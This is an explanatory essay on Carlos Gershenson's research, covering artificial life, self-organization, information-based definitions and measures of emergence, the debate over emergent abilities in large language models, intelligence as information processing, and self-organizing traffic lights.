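# Carlos Gershenson on artificial life, emergence and artificial intelligence

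## Artificial life and Gershenson's part in it

Carlos Gershenson is a Mexican researcher who studies complex systems, whose parts interact so much that studying each part alone reveals little. He was a research professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) from 2008 to 2023 before moving to Binghamton University in New York State, according to Binghamton's profile page *Carlos Gershenson-Garcia*. His work ranges from traffic lights to the philosophy of science, and a good part of it concerns life and intelligence. He describes emergence as information that is present at one scale and absent at another, a scale being a level of description, such as molecules or cells. In his view, intelligence is information processing that serves an agent's goals, and it does not depend on any particular material. He also argues that current AI methods have built-in limits. He has worked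 on such questions since 2002 in the field of artificial life, or ALife.

### Building life in order to understand it

ALife researchers study life by building systems that reproduce some of its properties, in software, robots or chemistry. The field formed after a workshop that Chris Langton, an American computer scientist, organized in Los Alamos, New Mexico, in September 1987. Langton contrasted biology, the study of life as we know it on Earth, with ALife, which would study "life as it could be". Dorin and Stepney (2024), in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, recall his stated aim of "a truly general theoretical biology", one that would hold for life anywhere and in any material. Such a theory is hard to develop by observation alone, because all known organisms share one ancestry. Biologists therefore have in effect a single example to generalize from, and ALife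 researchers try to make more.

People had tried to create artificial life before 1987. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil, Froese and Gershenson, 2014) begins its history with myths and mechanical ducks. It dates the first formal model to 1951, when the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to understand how anything can copy itself. With Stanislaw Ulam he devised the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states based on their own state and those of their neighbours, and he designed a pattern that could reproduce itself on the grid. The paper divides the modern field into "soft" ALife (simulations), which makes up most of the research, "hard" ALife (robots) and "wet" ALife (biochemistry).

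The most famous cellular automaton is the Game of Life, by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell of a square grid is either alive or dead, and has eight neighbours. All the cells update at once at every step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Some starting patterns produce gliders, shapes of five live cells that reappear one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. None of the rules is about gliders or movement. The rules are enough to compute the next state of the grid, and an observer who talks about gliders is adding a description.

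Craig Reynolds's "boids" (1987) are simulated birds that follow three rules as they move through continuous space. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni, Werfel and Sayama, 2020) lists the rules as cohesion (stay close to the others), alignment (fly in a similar direction) and separation (avoid crowding and collisions). A natural-looking flock forms, although no boid leads or has a plan of the flock.

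In hard ALife, Michael Rubenstein and colleagues reported in 2014 on the Kilobots, a swarm of more than a thousand small robots that arrange themselves into shapes although each robot exchanges messages only with robots close by. Wet ALife includes xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells that researchers designed with the help of a computer, and protocells, simple chemical systems that imitate some functions of a living cell. One kind of protocell is a droplet of decanol, an oily alcohol. Siqueiros-García, Froese and colleagues describe in *ALife and Society* (2018) how such droplets, under certain conditions, change shape and grow appendages that resemble those of bacteria or the axons of nerve cells.

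A convincing simulated flock shows that local rules can produce flocking without a leader, but not that starlings follow those rules, since other rules might produce much the same flock. Simulations are also simpler than the world, and Gershenson and his co-authors point out that some phenomena become evident only in experiments with real hardware. But robots cost money and take up space, which kept these experiments small for a long time.

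### What artificial life shares with AI

Both fields go back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which began in the 1940s. Cyberneticians described systems by their organization rather than by what they were made of. In *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gershenson (2024) calls cybernetics the first effort across disciplines to study phenomena independently of their substrate. Because organization can be described in terms of information, machines that store and process information would become very important.

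Aguilar and colleagues illustrate the importance of organization with a thought experiment by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which the whole biosphere is put into a giant blender. The same kinds of molecules remain for a while, but nothing organizes their production any more, and the complex ones soon decay. A list of ingredients therefore leaves out something essential to life. This seems right to me, but it shows only that the right molecules are not enough without organization. It leaves open whether the right organization is enough without the molecules. That would also have to be true for a program to be alive or intelligent, rather than a model of something alive or intelligent.

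Gershenson credits the personal computer with the rise of ALife and the science of complexity in the 1980s. He borrows a comparison from the physicist Heinz Pagels, who called computers telescopes for complexity. Just as nobody could detect a planet beyond Saturn before the telescope, nobody could follow more than a few interacting variables on a blackboard before the computer. Gershenson gives fractals as a parallel case. Gaston Julia and Pierre Fatou studied the mathematics behind them early in the twentieth century, but hardly anyone took it further until Benoît Mandelbrot, at IBM, had machines that could draw the shapes. Gershenson admits in a footnote that Mandelbrot also had other links to the subject, since he had been Julia's student and an uncle had suggested it to him. The timing fits AI less well, because governments were funding AI projects before personal computers spread, and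 commercial AI was in one of its slumps when they did.

Aguilar and colleagues place ALife closer to biology, because its models mimic nature, and AI closer to psychology, because it has mainly focused on human intelligence. They also distinguish the fields by method. In most traditional AI, a central controller makes decisions using information about the whole system, whereas an ALife model typically consists of many simple agents, each responding to what is happening around it.

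The contrast in method holds less well today, because it fits AI built on hand-written rules, whereas neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Gershenson acknowledged in 2024 that most such networks are implicitly self-organizing. Inman Harvey, who co-supervised Gershenson's master's thesis at the University of Sussex, goes further in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), where he credits the cybernetic, ALife-inspired approach with making the advances of deep learning possible.

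The difference in purpose has lasted better. Harvey observes that AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, and that these tools have no motivations of their own. He infers that if robots ever seem to be "taking over", the blame may lie entirely with their human users. That inference is rather quick, since a tool can also do damage that no user intended. Many ALife researchers instead seek autonomy. A roboticist may call a robot autonomous if it moves around without remote control, but Aguilar and colleagues describe a stronger sense, common in ALife, in which an autonomous system produces and maintains itself and acts on its own goals. Not everyone in the field accepts that such a system has to be useful. Takashi Ikegami, a complexity scientist at the University of Tokyo, told Scientific American that asking about the merit of artificial life is like asking about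 the merit of your grandmother.

### When to call a system self-organizing

Self-organization has been Gershenson's main subject since his doctorate. Researchers use the term when they see a global pattern that comes from the interactions of the parts and that no leader or outside controller imposes, as in flocks, swarms and gliders. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby introduced the term "self-organizing system" in 1947.

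Self-organization is harder to define strictly, because one has to settle what the system is, what counts as organization and where the "self" lies. Gershenson and Francis Heylighen showed in 2003 that the same system can be organizing or disorganizing, depending on which variables the observer chooses. For example, a simulation might start with boids on a regular grid, each heading in a random direction. As the flock forms, the headings line up and become easier to predict, but the grid breaks up, so whether an observer finds more order or less depends on whether they measure headings or positions.

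Gershenson therefore asks instead when it is *useful* to call a system self-organizing. He answers that the description helps when an observer wants to know how two scales affect each other. For example, the behaviour of individual birds produces the flock, and facts about the flock help to explain what an individual bird does. The description adds little when the observer is interested in only one scale. Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues give as examples a study of one robot and its surroundings, and most traditional evolutionary algorithms, in which the individuals of a population do not interact.

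Throughout his work, Gershenson chooses descriptions for their usefulness. In an EMCSR interview, *Carlos Gershenson*, he explains that changing a description does not change the thing described, so researchers are free to look for descriptions by "seeking usefulness, not truth". The drawback is that two people with different interests can disagree about whether a flock is self-organizing without either necessarily being wrong, so the term no longer picks out a natural class of systems. Gershenson and his co-authors accept this because, they argue, observers make all descriptions and so make them partly subjective. The term is still not arbitrary, because once two observers have agreed on the scales and variables, they can measure whether order increased.

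The usefulness is more concrete for engineers. Some of their problems, such as city traffic, are non-stationary. They change over time, so a solution worked out in advance may be obsolete by the time it is in place. In the interview, Gershenson describes designing the interactions among the elements and letting them keep adjusting as conditions change. He says that self-organizing traffic lights cut average waiting times by 50% compared with traditional methods.

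The 2020 review also classifies the self-organizing systems that ALife researchers have built. It distinguishes processes inside an individual from those among individuals, and direct interaction between parts from interaction through traces left in the surroundings, such as ants' pheromones. Biologists call this indirect coordination stigmergy. It is slower than direct interaction, but the parts need not be in the same place at the same time, and the traces can build up into elaborate structures. Interaction inside an individual is usually direct, because the surroundings are by definition outside, so the scheme has three columns instead of four.

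| Branch | Inside an individual | Among individuals, direct | Among individuals, through traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Cellular automata, artificial neural networks | Boids | Ant colony optimization, a search method modelled on ant trails |
| Hard | Robots that learn a model of their own body | Kilobots | TERMES, robots that build structures in the manner of termites |
| Wet | Protocells | Xenobots | Slime mold machines |

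The column a process belongs in also depends on the scale the observer picks. The growth of an embryo takes place among individuals if one is describing cells, but inside an individual if one is describing the organism.

### Posts, conferences and a special issue

Gershenson gave his first talk at an ALife conference in Sydney in December 2002, the year he finished his master's degree and began a doctorate in Brussels. According to his candidate statement, published by the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL, 2015), he ran the society's website until 2010 and was book and software review editor of the journal *Artificial Life* from 2004 to 2011. He has not been its editor-in-chief, a post that Alan Dorin and Susan Stepney took in 2021 (Dorin and Stepney, 2021, *News from the New Co-Editors in Chief*).

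He also co-chaired the society's 2016 conference, ALIFE XV, held in Cancún on July 4–8, the first in the series in Latin America. Its theme was what the synthetic study of living systems can contribute to societies. The organizers received 174 submissions and accepted 130, and Gershenson edited the *Proceedings of the Artificial Life Conference 2016* with Tom Froese and four others. In October 2015 he was one of 15 candidates for five places on the society's board, but the ISAL announcement of the winners does not include him. ISAL (2025) does not list him among the newly elected or renewed members either.

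Gershenson's most senior posts are in the wider study of complex systems. His homepage lists him as editor-in-chief of *Complexity Digest* since 2007 and president of the Complex Systems Society for 2024–2027. He had been the society's vice-president secretary from 2021.

Gershenson and Tom Lenaerts guest-edited a July 2008 issue of *Artificial Life* on the evolution of complexity, which grew out of a workshop they held at the 2006 ALife conference in Indiana. In their editorial, *Evolution of Complexity* (Gershenson and Lenaerts, 2007), they start from the common view that complexity has increased in the universe and ask, among other things, how to measure the increase. The issue's ten articles did not agree. Dominique Chu recommended giving up formal definitions of complexity for the time being and using the word informally. Nicholas Geard and Janet Wiles mapped how complexity varies across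 simulated evolutionary landscapes and found that different definitions gave different gradients on the same landscape. Gershenson and Lenaerts concluded that researchers probably do not need a single definition, because different ones are useful in different contexts.

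## Emergence defined and measured as information

Emergence usually means that a whole has properties its parts lack. A bar of gold is yellow and malleable, although no single gold atom is either. British philosophers wrote about such cases in the nineteenth century, and interest revived once computers let researchers simulate many interacting parts. Researchers still don't agree on a definition. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2021; published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2023) proposes one in terms of information.

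### From surprise to scale

Gershenson thinks complexity science met scepticism in the 1980s and 1990s partly because some researchers called emergent properties "surprising" or "unexpected". He objects that surprise measures ignorance. A glider in the Game of Life may surprise someone who has only read the rules, but not someone who has watched a hundred of them. If emergence were surprise, gliders would stop being emergent once people understood them.

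Gershenson defines emergence as information that is present at one scale and absent at another. Life, for example, is present at the scale of cells and absent at the scale of molecules. The scales can also be temporal, such as seconds and years. He counts a Mexican wave in a stadium as emergent, but not the flow of light traffic, which follows from what each driver does alone. He says that if a large-scale property can be fully derived from the small-scale description, giving it a separate name is only a convenience.

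That condition is harder to apply than it looks. *Self-Organizing Systems* (Gershenson, 2024) gives the example of carbon. Someone who knows everything about single carbon atoms still cannot tell whether they belong to diamond or graphite, because the difference lies in how the atoms interact. But a description of all the atoms that included their positions and bonds would distinguish the two materials. Similarly, anyone who knows the state of every cell in the Game of Life can find every glider. "Absent" therefore has to mean either absent from the description an observer is using or impossible to derive in practice, and Gershenson uses both meanings.

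Gershenson is comfortable with this imprecision. He thinks emergence, like life, comes in degrees, and he argues that sharp definitions tend to work only in particular contexts. He also leaves aside whether emergence exists independently of observers, and asks when it is useful to describe something in terms of emergence. His answer, as with self-organization, is that it is useful when someone wants to relate two scales.

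### Weak emergence, strong emergence and downward causation

Weak emergence, the less controversial kind, requires only computational irreducibility, according to Gershenson. A process is computationally irreducible if its outcome can be found only by going through its steps. The Game of Life is irreducible in general, because some of its patterns can carry out any computation, and no formula gives the result of every computation in advance. Gershenson traces irreducibility to interactions, which produce information that was not in the initial conditions. In a deterministic system, this can only mean that nobody could read the information off the initial conditions without running the process. Gershenson adds that irreducibility may matter less in practice than in theory, since researchers can run many cases and learn the regularities afterwards. That knowledge goes out of date if the problem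 changes.

Gershenson's standard example of weak emergence, the glider, does not quite fit the definition. There is a very simple shortcut for finding the position of a lone glider on an empty grid without simulating every step. After four million steps, it will be one million cells along the diagonal. The glider fits better with his looser 2024 description of weak emergence in terms of properties that an observer describes.

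Emergence is strong when the information at one scale cannot be derived from all the information at another. Many scientists reject strong emergence because it seems to imply downward causation, in which a pattern at a higher scale influences its own parts. Gershenson accepts downward causation and gives several examples. A living cell produces molecules that would not otherwise exist and maintains the conditions that keep them from degrading. People dig up a mountain because they have agreed to value a mineral under it, which nobody could predict from the laws of physics alone. He argues that even in the Game of Life, one can describe the states of the cells as resulting from the movement of a glider, as well as the other way around.

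The glider is the weakest of these examples, because the rules already determine the state of every grid cell and the glider adds no further effect. Gershenson partly concedes this when he calls downward causation simply the effect of a change of scales. The living cell is a better example, since one cannot explain why a particular protein exists without mentioning organisms and their history. The explanation must therefore include the higher scale, but this does not give the cell any causal power beyond that of its molecules and their surroundings.

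Gershenson points out that a currency can lose value while the atoms of the coins stay the same, and he concludes that value is informational and not physical. The example shows that the value is not in the coin, but it could still be in the physical state of everything else involved, including people's brains, bank records and price lists. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, classify emergence by how a small-scale theory relates to a large-scale one, and like Gershenson they avoid defining it by surprise. In what they call nonlocal emergence, the state of the small parts fixes the large-scale entity, but no local group of parts corresponds to it. Their example is a treaty, and money seems to fit the same category.

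Carroll and Parola classify the glider as local emergence of the kind they call incompressible, because there is hardly a shorter way to define a glider than to list the states of its cells. They hold that downward causation, strictly speaking, is impossible in both local and nonlocal emergence, since the small-scale dynamics already determine what the parts do. Only their "augmented" emergence comes close to strong emergence. In it, the large-scale theory contains something absent from the small-scale one, so the small-scale laws would not be enough to predict what happens. Gershenson says that the molecules in a cell violate no law of physics or chemistry, so it is hard to see how his examples could be augmented emergence.

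In 2024 Gershenson offered a more modest account, conjecturing that strongly emergent properties are not computable *in practice*, and that this is why a lower-scale description cannot predict them. The conjecture is compatible with downward causation but does not depend on it. He says that nobody can prove it, for reasons similar to why nobody can prove that a number is random. He also reports that David Wolpert, a complexity researcher who does not believe in downward causation, allows that it may sometimes be easier in practice to predict the lower scale from the higher one. Wolpert compares this to the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse.

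This account is easier to defend, but it brings back a version of the problem Gershenson found in "surprising". What people can compute in practice depends on their computers and methods, so a property could stop being strongly emergent as these improve. The two kinds also become harder to distinguish, because an irreducible process with enough steps is not computable in practice either. Gershenson could probably accept both consequences, since he already treats emergence as a matter of degree. But "strong" would then mean very hard to derive, which is much less than most defenders of strong emergence want.

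### Measuring emergence with Shannon information

Gershenson measures emergence with a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 for the study of telecommunication. Shannon information measures how unpredictable the next symbol from a source is, given the probabilities of the symbols and regardless of their meaning. A source that sends only zeros provides no information, because the receiver knows what is coming. A fair coin provides the maximum for two symbols, one bit per toss.

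Gershenson reasons that if emergence is new information, its measure E can be Shannon's:

E = −K Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, with K = 1 / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the probability of symbol i and n is the number of possible symbols. The constant K keeps E between 0 and 1. Shannon information also measures disorder (entropy), and self-organization, S, is an increase in order, so he sets S = 1 − E. Complexity, C, is the balance of the two, C = 4ES, where the 4 makes the maximum equal to 1.

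K is 1 for a binary string. If 10% of the symbols in a long string are ones, placed at random, the ones contribute 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 to E and the zeros contribute 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.14. So E ≈ 0.47, S ≈ 0.53 and C ≈ 4 × 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 1.00, almost the maximum complexity. C is 0 for both a sequence of fair coin flips (E = 1, S = 0) and a constant string (E = 0, S = 1).

One can also apply the formula at a larger scale by treating each block of symbols as a single symbol and dividing the result by the block's length. The last column of the table shows the results for blocks of ten.

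| Long binary string | E | S | C | E in blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% ones, at random | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| A one at every tenth place | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 010101… | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, tested the measures on random Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman devised to model how genes switch each other on and off. Each node is on or off, and a randomly generated table determines its next state from the current states of its inputs. Most nodes soon stop changing if each has few inputs, but if each has many, most keep changing and small disturbances spread. Between these two regimes is a critical region, which many researchers associate with life and computation because it combines stability with the capacity to change.

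Gershenson and Fernández ran 1,000 networks of 100 nodes, varying the number of inputs. They let each network run for 1,000 steps from a random start, recorded another 1,000, computed the measures for each node's history and averaged them. E was low and S high in sparsely connected networks, and the reverse was true in densely connected ones. C was highest when nodes had between two and three inputs on average. *Heterogeneity extends criticality* (Sánchez-Puig, Zapata and colleagues, 2022) gives three example networks of 40 nodes, run for 100 steps, in which C was 0.06 with one input per node, 0.995 with two and 0.47 with five.

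C was bound to peak somewhere, because it is defined to be high when E is intermediate, and E passes through intermediate values as networks go from frozen to noisy. The location of the peak is better evidence that C tracks criticality. In theory, the critical point is at exactly two inputs per node for infinitely large networks and between two and three for finite ones, and C peaks there even though its formula doesn't include the number of inputs. Sánchez-Puig and colleagues found a similar match in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. They also found that C stays high over a wider range of networks when some nodes have many more connections than others and nodes update at different speeds. If C is a good guide to criticality, evolution may not have to tune such networks very finely.

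### Does E measure emergence?

E is highest for pure noise, which hardly anyone would call a good example of emergence, and S is highest for a system in which nothing happens. Gershenson and Fernández accept both results. They say that noise has the highest emergence because the most information is emerging, and they consider a frozen state more organized than a complex pattern, in line with thermodynamics. Gershenson adds that typical examples are not extremes. A flock with E = 1 would constantly produce new information and have no organization, and a flock with S = 1 would never change. Real flocks lie in between, where C is high.

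This is a reasonable defence of C, but it weakens the case for calling E emergence. If the best examples have middling values of E, a higher E does not mean more emergence in the sense that originally interested people. C can also be high when there are no interactions, although Gershenson elsewhere defines complexity by interactions that make parts hard to study separately. A biased coin that lands heads one time in ten scores C ≈ 1.00, yet no toss affects any other.

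The scores also depend on how the observer reads the string. The string 010101… has E = 1 symbol by symbol, because zeros and ones are equally common, but E = 0 in blocks of two, because every block is the same. Gershenson and Fernández found the same effect in simple cellular automata with a single row of cells. Under one rule, most cells flicker on and off, so E is above 0.5 for single steps but falls to 0 for pairs of steps. Other rules produce regular diagonal stripes, which give each cell a high C even though the automaton only passes a pattern along.

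Gershenson replies, as he does for self-organization, that observers must first agree on a frame of reference. This works for 010101…, since two people who agree on the block length will get the same value of E. But it doesn't settle which length they should choose, so Gershenson and Fernández recommend computing E at several scales and comparing the results.

The mismatch between the formula and the definition is more serious. The definition is about two scales, but the formula gives the entropy of a single probability distribution. Gershenson and Fernández began with the ratio of a process's output information to its input information, and they treated a change of scale as one such process. They then assumed a random input, whose information is 1, so the ratio reduced to the output information. But a cable that perfectly copies a random string also has an output information of 1, so it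 gets the maximum E even though everything in the output was already in the input.

In *Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson says that E should cover only the information that is absent from the other scale. This would fix the mismatch, but the difficult part is establishing what is absent, which has to be done before the formula can be used. His most general reply is that a measure need only be useful in its context, and that his 2023 paper was meant to explore the concept, not to defend a measure. Researchers have applied E to various subjects, including lakes and languages. It takes little computation and measures variety well, and it could be called a measure of variety without losing anything.

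The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds the comparison of scales into the measure. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he starts from a table of the probabilities of moving from each state of a system to every other. He scores how reliably each state leads to a particular next state and how distinct the effects of different states are. Then he merges some states into larger ones and calculates the score again. If it rises, the larger scale contributes something to the system's causal workings. In a six-state example from *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025), the original description scores 0.63. Merging the states into well-chosen pairs raises the score to 0.84, and a poor grouping lowers it to 0.13. Noise scores 0, and so does a system in which every state leads to the same one.

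This method requires knowing the whole table, and even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. A system in which every state leads to a different successor also has the top score from the start, so no larger scale can improve on it. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) use a different comparison, which they tried on simulated flocks of ten boids. They measure how well a property of the whole flock predicts its own future, and subtract what the individual boids predict about that future. Both methods are closer to Gershenson's definition than E is.

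### Emergent abilities in large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if only larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller ones. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%.

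In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score the answers. For example, a ten-symbol answer might count as correct only if all ten symbols are right. If the chance of getting each symbol right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. Wei and colleagues had already considered this possibility. On six tasks they found that a finer measure improved while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right.

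The reply does not cover every case. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve below a minimum number of layers, however one scores it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) ask whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a coarse measure but gradual on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

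Gershenson, like Wei and colleagues, defines emergence as something present at one scale and absent at another, but he means something different by "scale". Wei and colleagues mean the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it, so they are comparing different systems. Gershenson means two descriptions of the same system. Under his definition, one should compare the whole network with its individual connections, and it does not matter whether an ability appeared suddenly or gradually. Nor does it matter whether anyone predicted it, given his objection to "surprising".

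Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also reject sudden jumps as the test of emergence. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece, and nobody would call that emergence. They count an LLM ability as emergent only if the network has formed new internal variables, far fewer than its connections, that explain and predict its behaviour without reference to the details. Researchers have to look inside the network to establish this, because extensive training may have built the ability in piece by piece, which would also produce good performance.

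Their most concrete candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it that nobody had given it. If the network uses this representation to choose moves, the state of the board is a much shorter explanation of its behaviour than a full list of its connection strengths. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that it caused the correct moves was weak.

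The argument over smooth and sudden curves is therefore not really about emergence in Gershenson's sense. His definition is too easy to satisfy to settle which abilities are emergent. No single connection in a network can add, so addition would count as emergent in any network that can do it, much as it would in a pocket calculator, since no single transistor can add. His measure, E, doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that produced random symbols would score highest. His question about usefulness is more helpful. Describing an LLM at a higher scale is worthwhile if the description predicts what the model will do more simply than a description of its connections would, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask researchers to demonstrate.

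## Intelligence as information processing and adaptation

Researchers don't agree on a definition of intelligence, just as they don't agree on one of emergence. In *Intelligence as Information Processing* (2021), Gershenson starts from a generalization of the Turing test that he credits to Mario Lagunez. A system performs an action, and an observer judges by some criterion whether it was intelligent. On this view, no behaviour is intelligent in itself, since an observer with other expectations might disagree.

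### Satisfaction and the observer

By Gershenson's own definition, an agent can be described as intelligent if it transforms information, inside itself or in its environment, to increase its satisfaction. Satisfaction (σ) measures, from 0 to 1, how far the agent has achieved its goals. The observer chooses those goals, the agent's boundaries and the scale at which to describe it.

Suppose an observer decides that an ant colony's goal is to collect 100 grams of food a day. It collects 40 grams, so σ = 0.4. Then a few ants find a richer patch and lay a pheromone trail on the way home, others follow it, and the colony collects 70 grams. σ rises to 0.7 because the ants turned what a few of them found into a trail the rest could use, so the colony counts as intelligent. If the wind had blown the extra 30 grams to the nest, σ would have risen just as much, but the increase would not count as intelligence.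 Another observer might take a single ant as the agent and survival as its goal. If that ant dies on the trail, its σ falls to 0 even though the colony's σ rises that day.

A thermostat seems to meet the definition too. If its goal is a room at 20°C and σ drops by 0.1 for every degree of error, σ is 0.7 at 17°C. The thermostat turns a temperature reading into a signal to the heater, and σ rises to 1. Gershenson would probably accept this. In *Computing Networks* (2010), he calls a system cognitive if it knows something, and he denies that anyone can draw a line between cognitive and non-cognitive systems. He prefers to compare kinds of cognition, and he mentions the thermostat as a simple case that works at a single scale. It can switch the heater on and off, but it can't change the rule for doing so.

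This reply is consistent, but σ does not help with the comparison. A thermostat in a well-insulated house may have a σ of 1 for weeks, while a physicist stuck on a hard problem has a σ near 0. To call the physicist more intelligent, one must also consider how many different goals an agent can pursue, or how much its circumstances can change before it fails. The definition gives a condition for calling something intelligent but does not measure how intelligent it is.

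### Brains and swarms

This permissive definition lets Gershenson apply the same terms to things without brains, including plants, bacterial colonies and societies. He mainly compares brains with insect swarms. According to the 2021 paper, a mammal's brain can have on the order of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. The largest recorded locust swarms, covering 200 square kilometres, also have on the order of 100 billion members. But neurons interact within milliseconds, about a thousand times faster than insects, which take seconds. Each neuron also has about a thousand connections on average, while insects interact only with their neighbours. Gershenson concludes that the difference might not matter much in theory but severely limits what swarms can do in practice.

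The theoretical half of this claim rests on the "computing networks" Gershenson described in 2010. A computing network, C(N, K, a, f), is a set of nodes N linked by edges K and used by an algorithm a to compute a function f. The table shows how an artificial neural network and ant colony optimization fit this definition.

| Part | Artificial neural network | Ant colony optimization |
|---|---|---|
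| Nodes, N | Units that compute an output from their weighted inputs | Places the simulated ants visit |
| Edges, K | Connections with adjustable weights | Trails with a length and an amount of pheromone |
| Algorithm, a | Adjusts the weights | Evaporates pheromone and adds more to good routes |
| Function, f | The network's output | The shortest route found |

Both systems work on two timescales. Signals cross the neural network, or ants build routes, quickly, while the algorithm changes the edges slowly. Gershenson argues that a network needs both timescales if the function it computes has to change over time. With only the fast one, it could look for answers to one problem, as the thermostat does, but could not switch to another.

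In 2021 he wrote that this formalism can show that a difference in substrate need not mean a theoretical difference in cognitive ability. The 2010 paper is more cautious and only conjectures, without formal proof, that the architectures have equal computing power. His reason is that one could build each out of the other, for example by having every node of a neural network run its own ant colony algorithm. Even a proof would apply to algorithms that a programmer can arrange at will, and would not show that real ants could arrange themselves to do whatever neurons do.

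### Would a simulated brain have a mind?

Gershenson thinks the substrate does not matter, but he argues that even a digital simulation of every elementary particle in a brain would not produce anything like a mind. A brain constantly interacts with a body and a world, and these interactions generate new information at several scales. A simulation would therefore have to include the body and the world, at all the scales relevant to the mind.

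Gershenson also argues, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of information is the use that agents make of it. His example comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who imagined simple vehicles whose sensors directly drive their wheels. Suppose a vehicle has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle veers left, towards the lamp. If microphones replace the light sensors, the vehicle heads for noise instead. The circuit is the same in both cases, so someone who examined only the circuit could not tell whether a strong signal meant light or sound.

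The vehicle does show that a circuit alone does not determine what its signals are about. Claiming that a simulated brain would have no mind is a bigger step. Dreamers have experiences even though they get very little information from their senses. Gershenson could reply that a dreamer's brain has spent years in a body, but an exact simulation would copy the results of those years too. The demand for several scales is also questionable if the simulation includes every particle. A program that updates each cell of the Game of Life produces gliders without extra code for them, and a complete physical simulation should similarly produce neurons and whatever neurons do. To deny this, Gershenson would need strong emergence in the full sense, which is the most contested part of his account.

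The argument is compatible with his view of substrates because it applies only to simulating a brain *alone*, not to a simulated brain that controls a robot or has a simulated body in a simulated world. The 2021 paper makes a related point about the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Once the machine has started, nothing outside it can change its program or data, and it gives a result only when it stops, whereas a mind keeps taking in information and responding. Gershenson adds that practical computers do not have this problem, since an operating system never finishes and is always ready for the next event.

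"Embodied intelligence" describes only part of Gershenson's view. Like supporters of embodied cognition, he thinks that minds and meaning depend on interaction with a body and a world. But his definition of intelligence requires only an agent that transforms information and an observer who assigns it goals, so a chess program qualifies without a body.

### Designing for problems that change

An agent's surroundings also affect how much intelligence it needs. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that life in larger and more complex groups favours individuals with more brainpower, who in turn form more complex groups. Gershenson extends this "social brain hypothesis" to environments in general. He notes that the trend can reverse, because individuals can process less information themselves when their group or surroundings process some of it for them.

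Engineers have a similar difficulty with non-stationary problems, which can change faster than an optimization method finds new answers. Gershenson proposes regulating how the parts of a system interact and letting them adapt. In his 2025 *npj Complexity* review, *Self-Organizing Systems*, he explains that designers then don't have to specify in advance the exact problem or how it will change. For example, in 2016 he and his colleagues changed how metro passengers get on and off trains in Mexico City, since they couldn't redesign the passengers themselves. He suggests doing the same with teachers and politicians, but this is more speculative because politicians may find ways around the new rules.

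The review also distinguishes self-organizing systems from merely distributed ones, in which each element does its share of the work without needing to interact with the others.

Zubillaga, Cruz and colleagues, including Gershenson, tested the approach in a simulated city in *Measuring the Complexity of Self-organizing Traffic Lights* (2014). Ten streets cross ten others, with 80 metres between intersections. Each street is a row of five-metre cells, and a car moves forward one cell per step if the next cell is free and the light allows it. They compared self-organizing lights with the "green wave" that many cities use, in which all the lights have the same fixed cycle and turn green one after another at the speed of the expected traffic. A car that catches one green light should catch the rest. But at most two directions can have a green wave at the same time, so queues build up in the others,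 and the timing fails when dense traffic slows the cars.

The self-organizing lights have no schedule and do not communicate with one another. Each intersection follows six rules. Under the most important one, the intersection adds the number of cars waiting at or approaching a red light to a counter at every step, and switches the lights when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 40, a single waiting car waits about 40 steps for a green light, and ten cars wait about four. Single cars therefore tend to wait until others join them, forming platoons large enough to turn the next light green before they reach it. Other rules set a minimum green time, hold the light for the last few cars of a platoon, and keep cars out of an intersection if the street beyond it is blocked.

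Zubillaga and colleagues tested 100 traffic densities, with 50 runs at each. They report that the self-organizing lights produced higher speeds and flows than the green wave at all densities, and that the results were close to the theoretical optimum. When cars filled between about 38% and 63% of the cells, every intersection was in constant use and traffic flowed at the maximum rate. Complete gridlock set in only at densities above about 95%.

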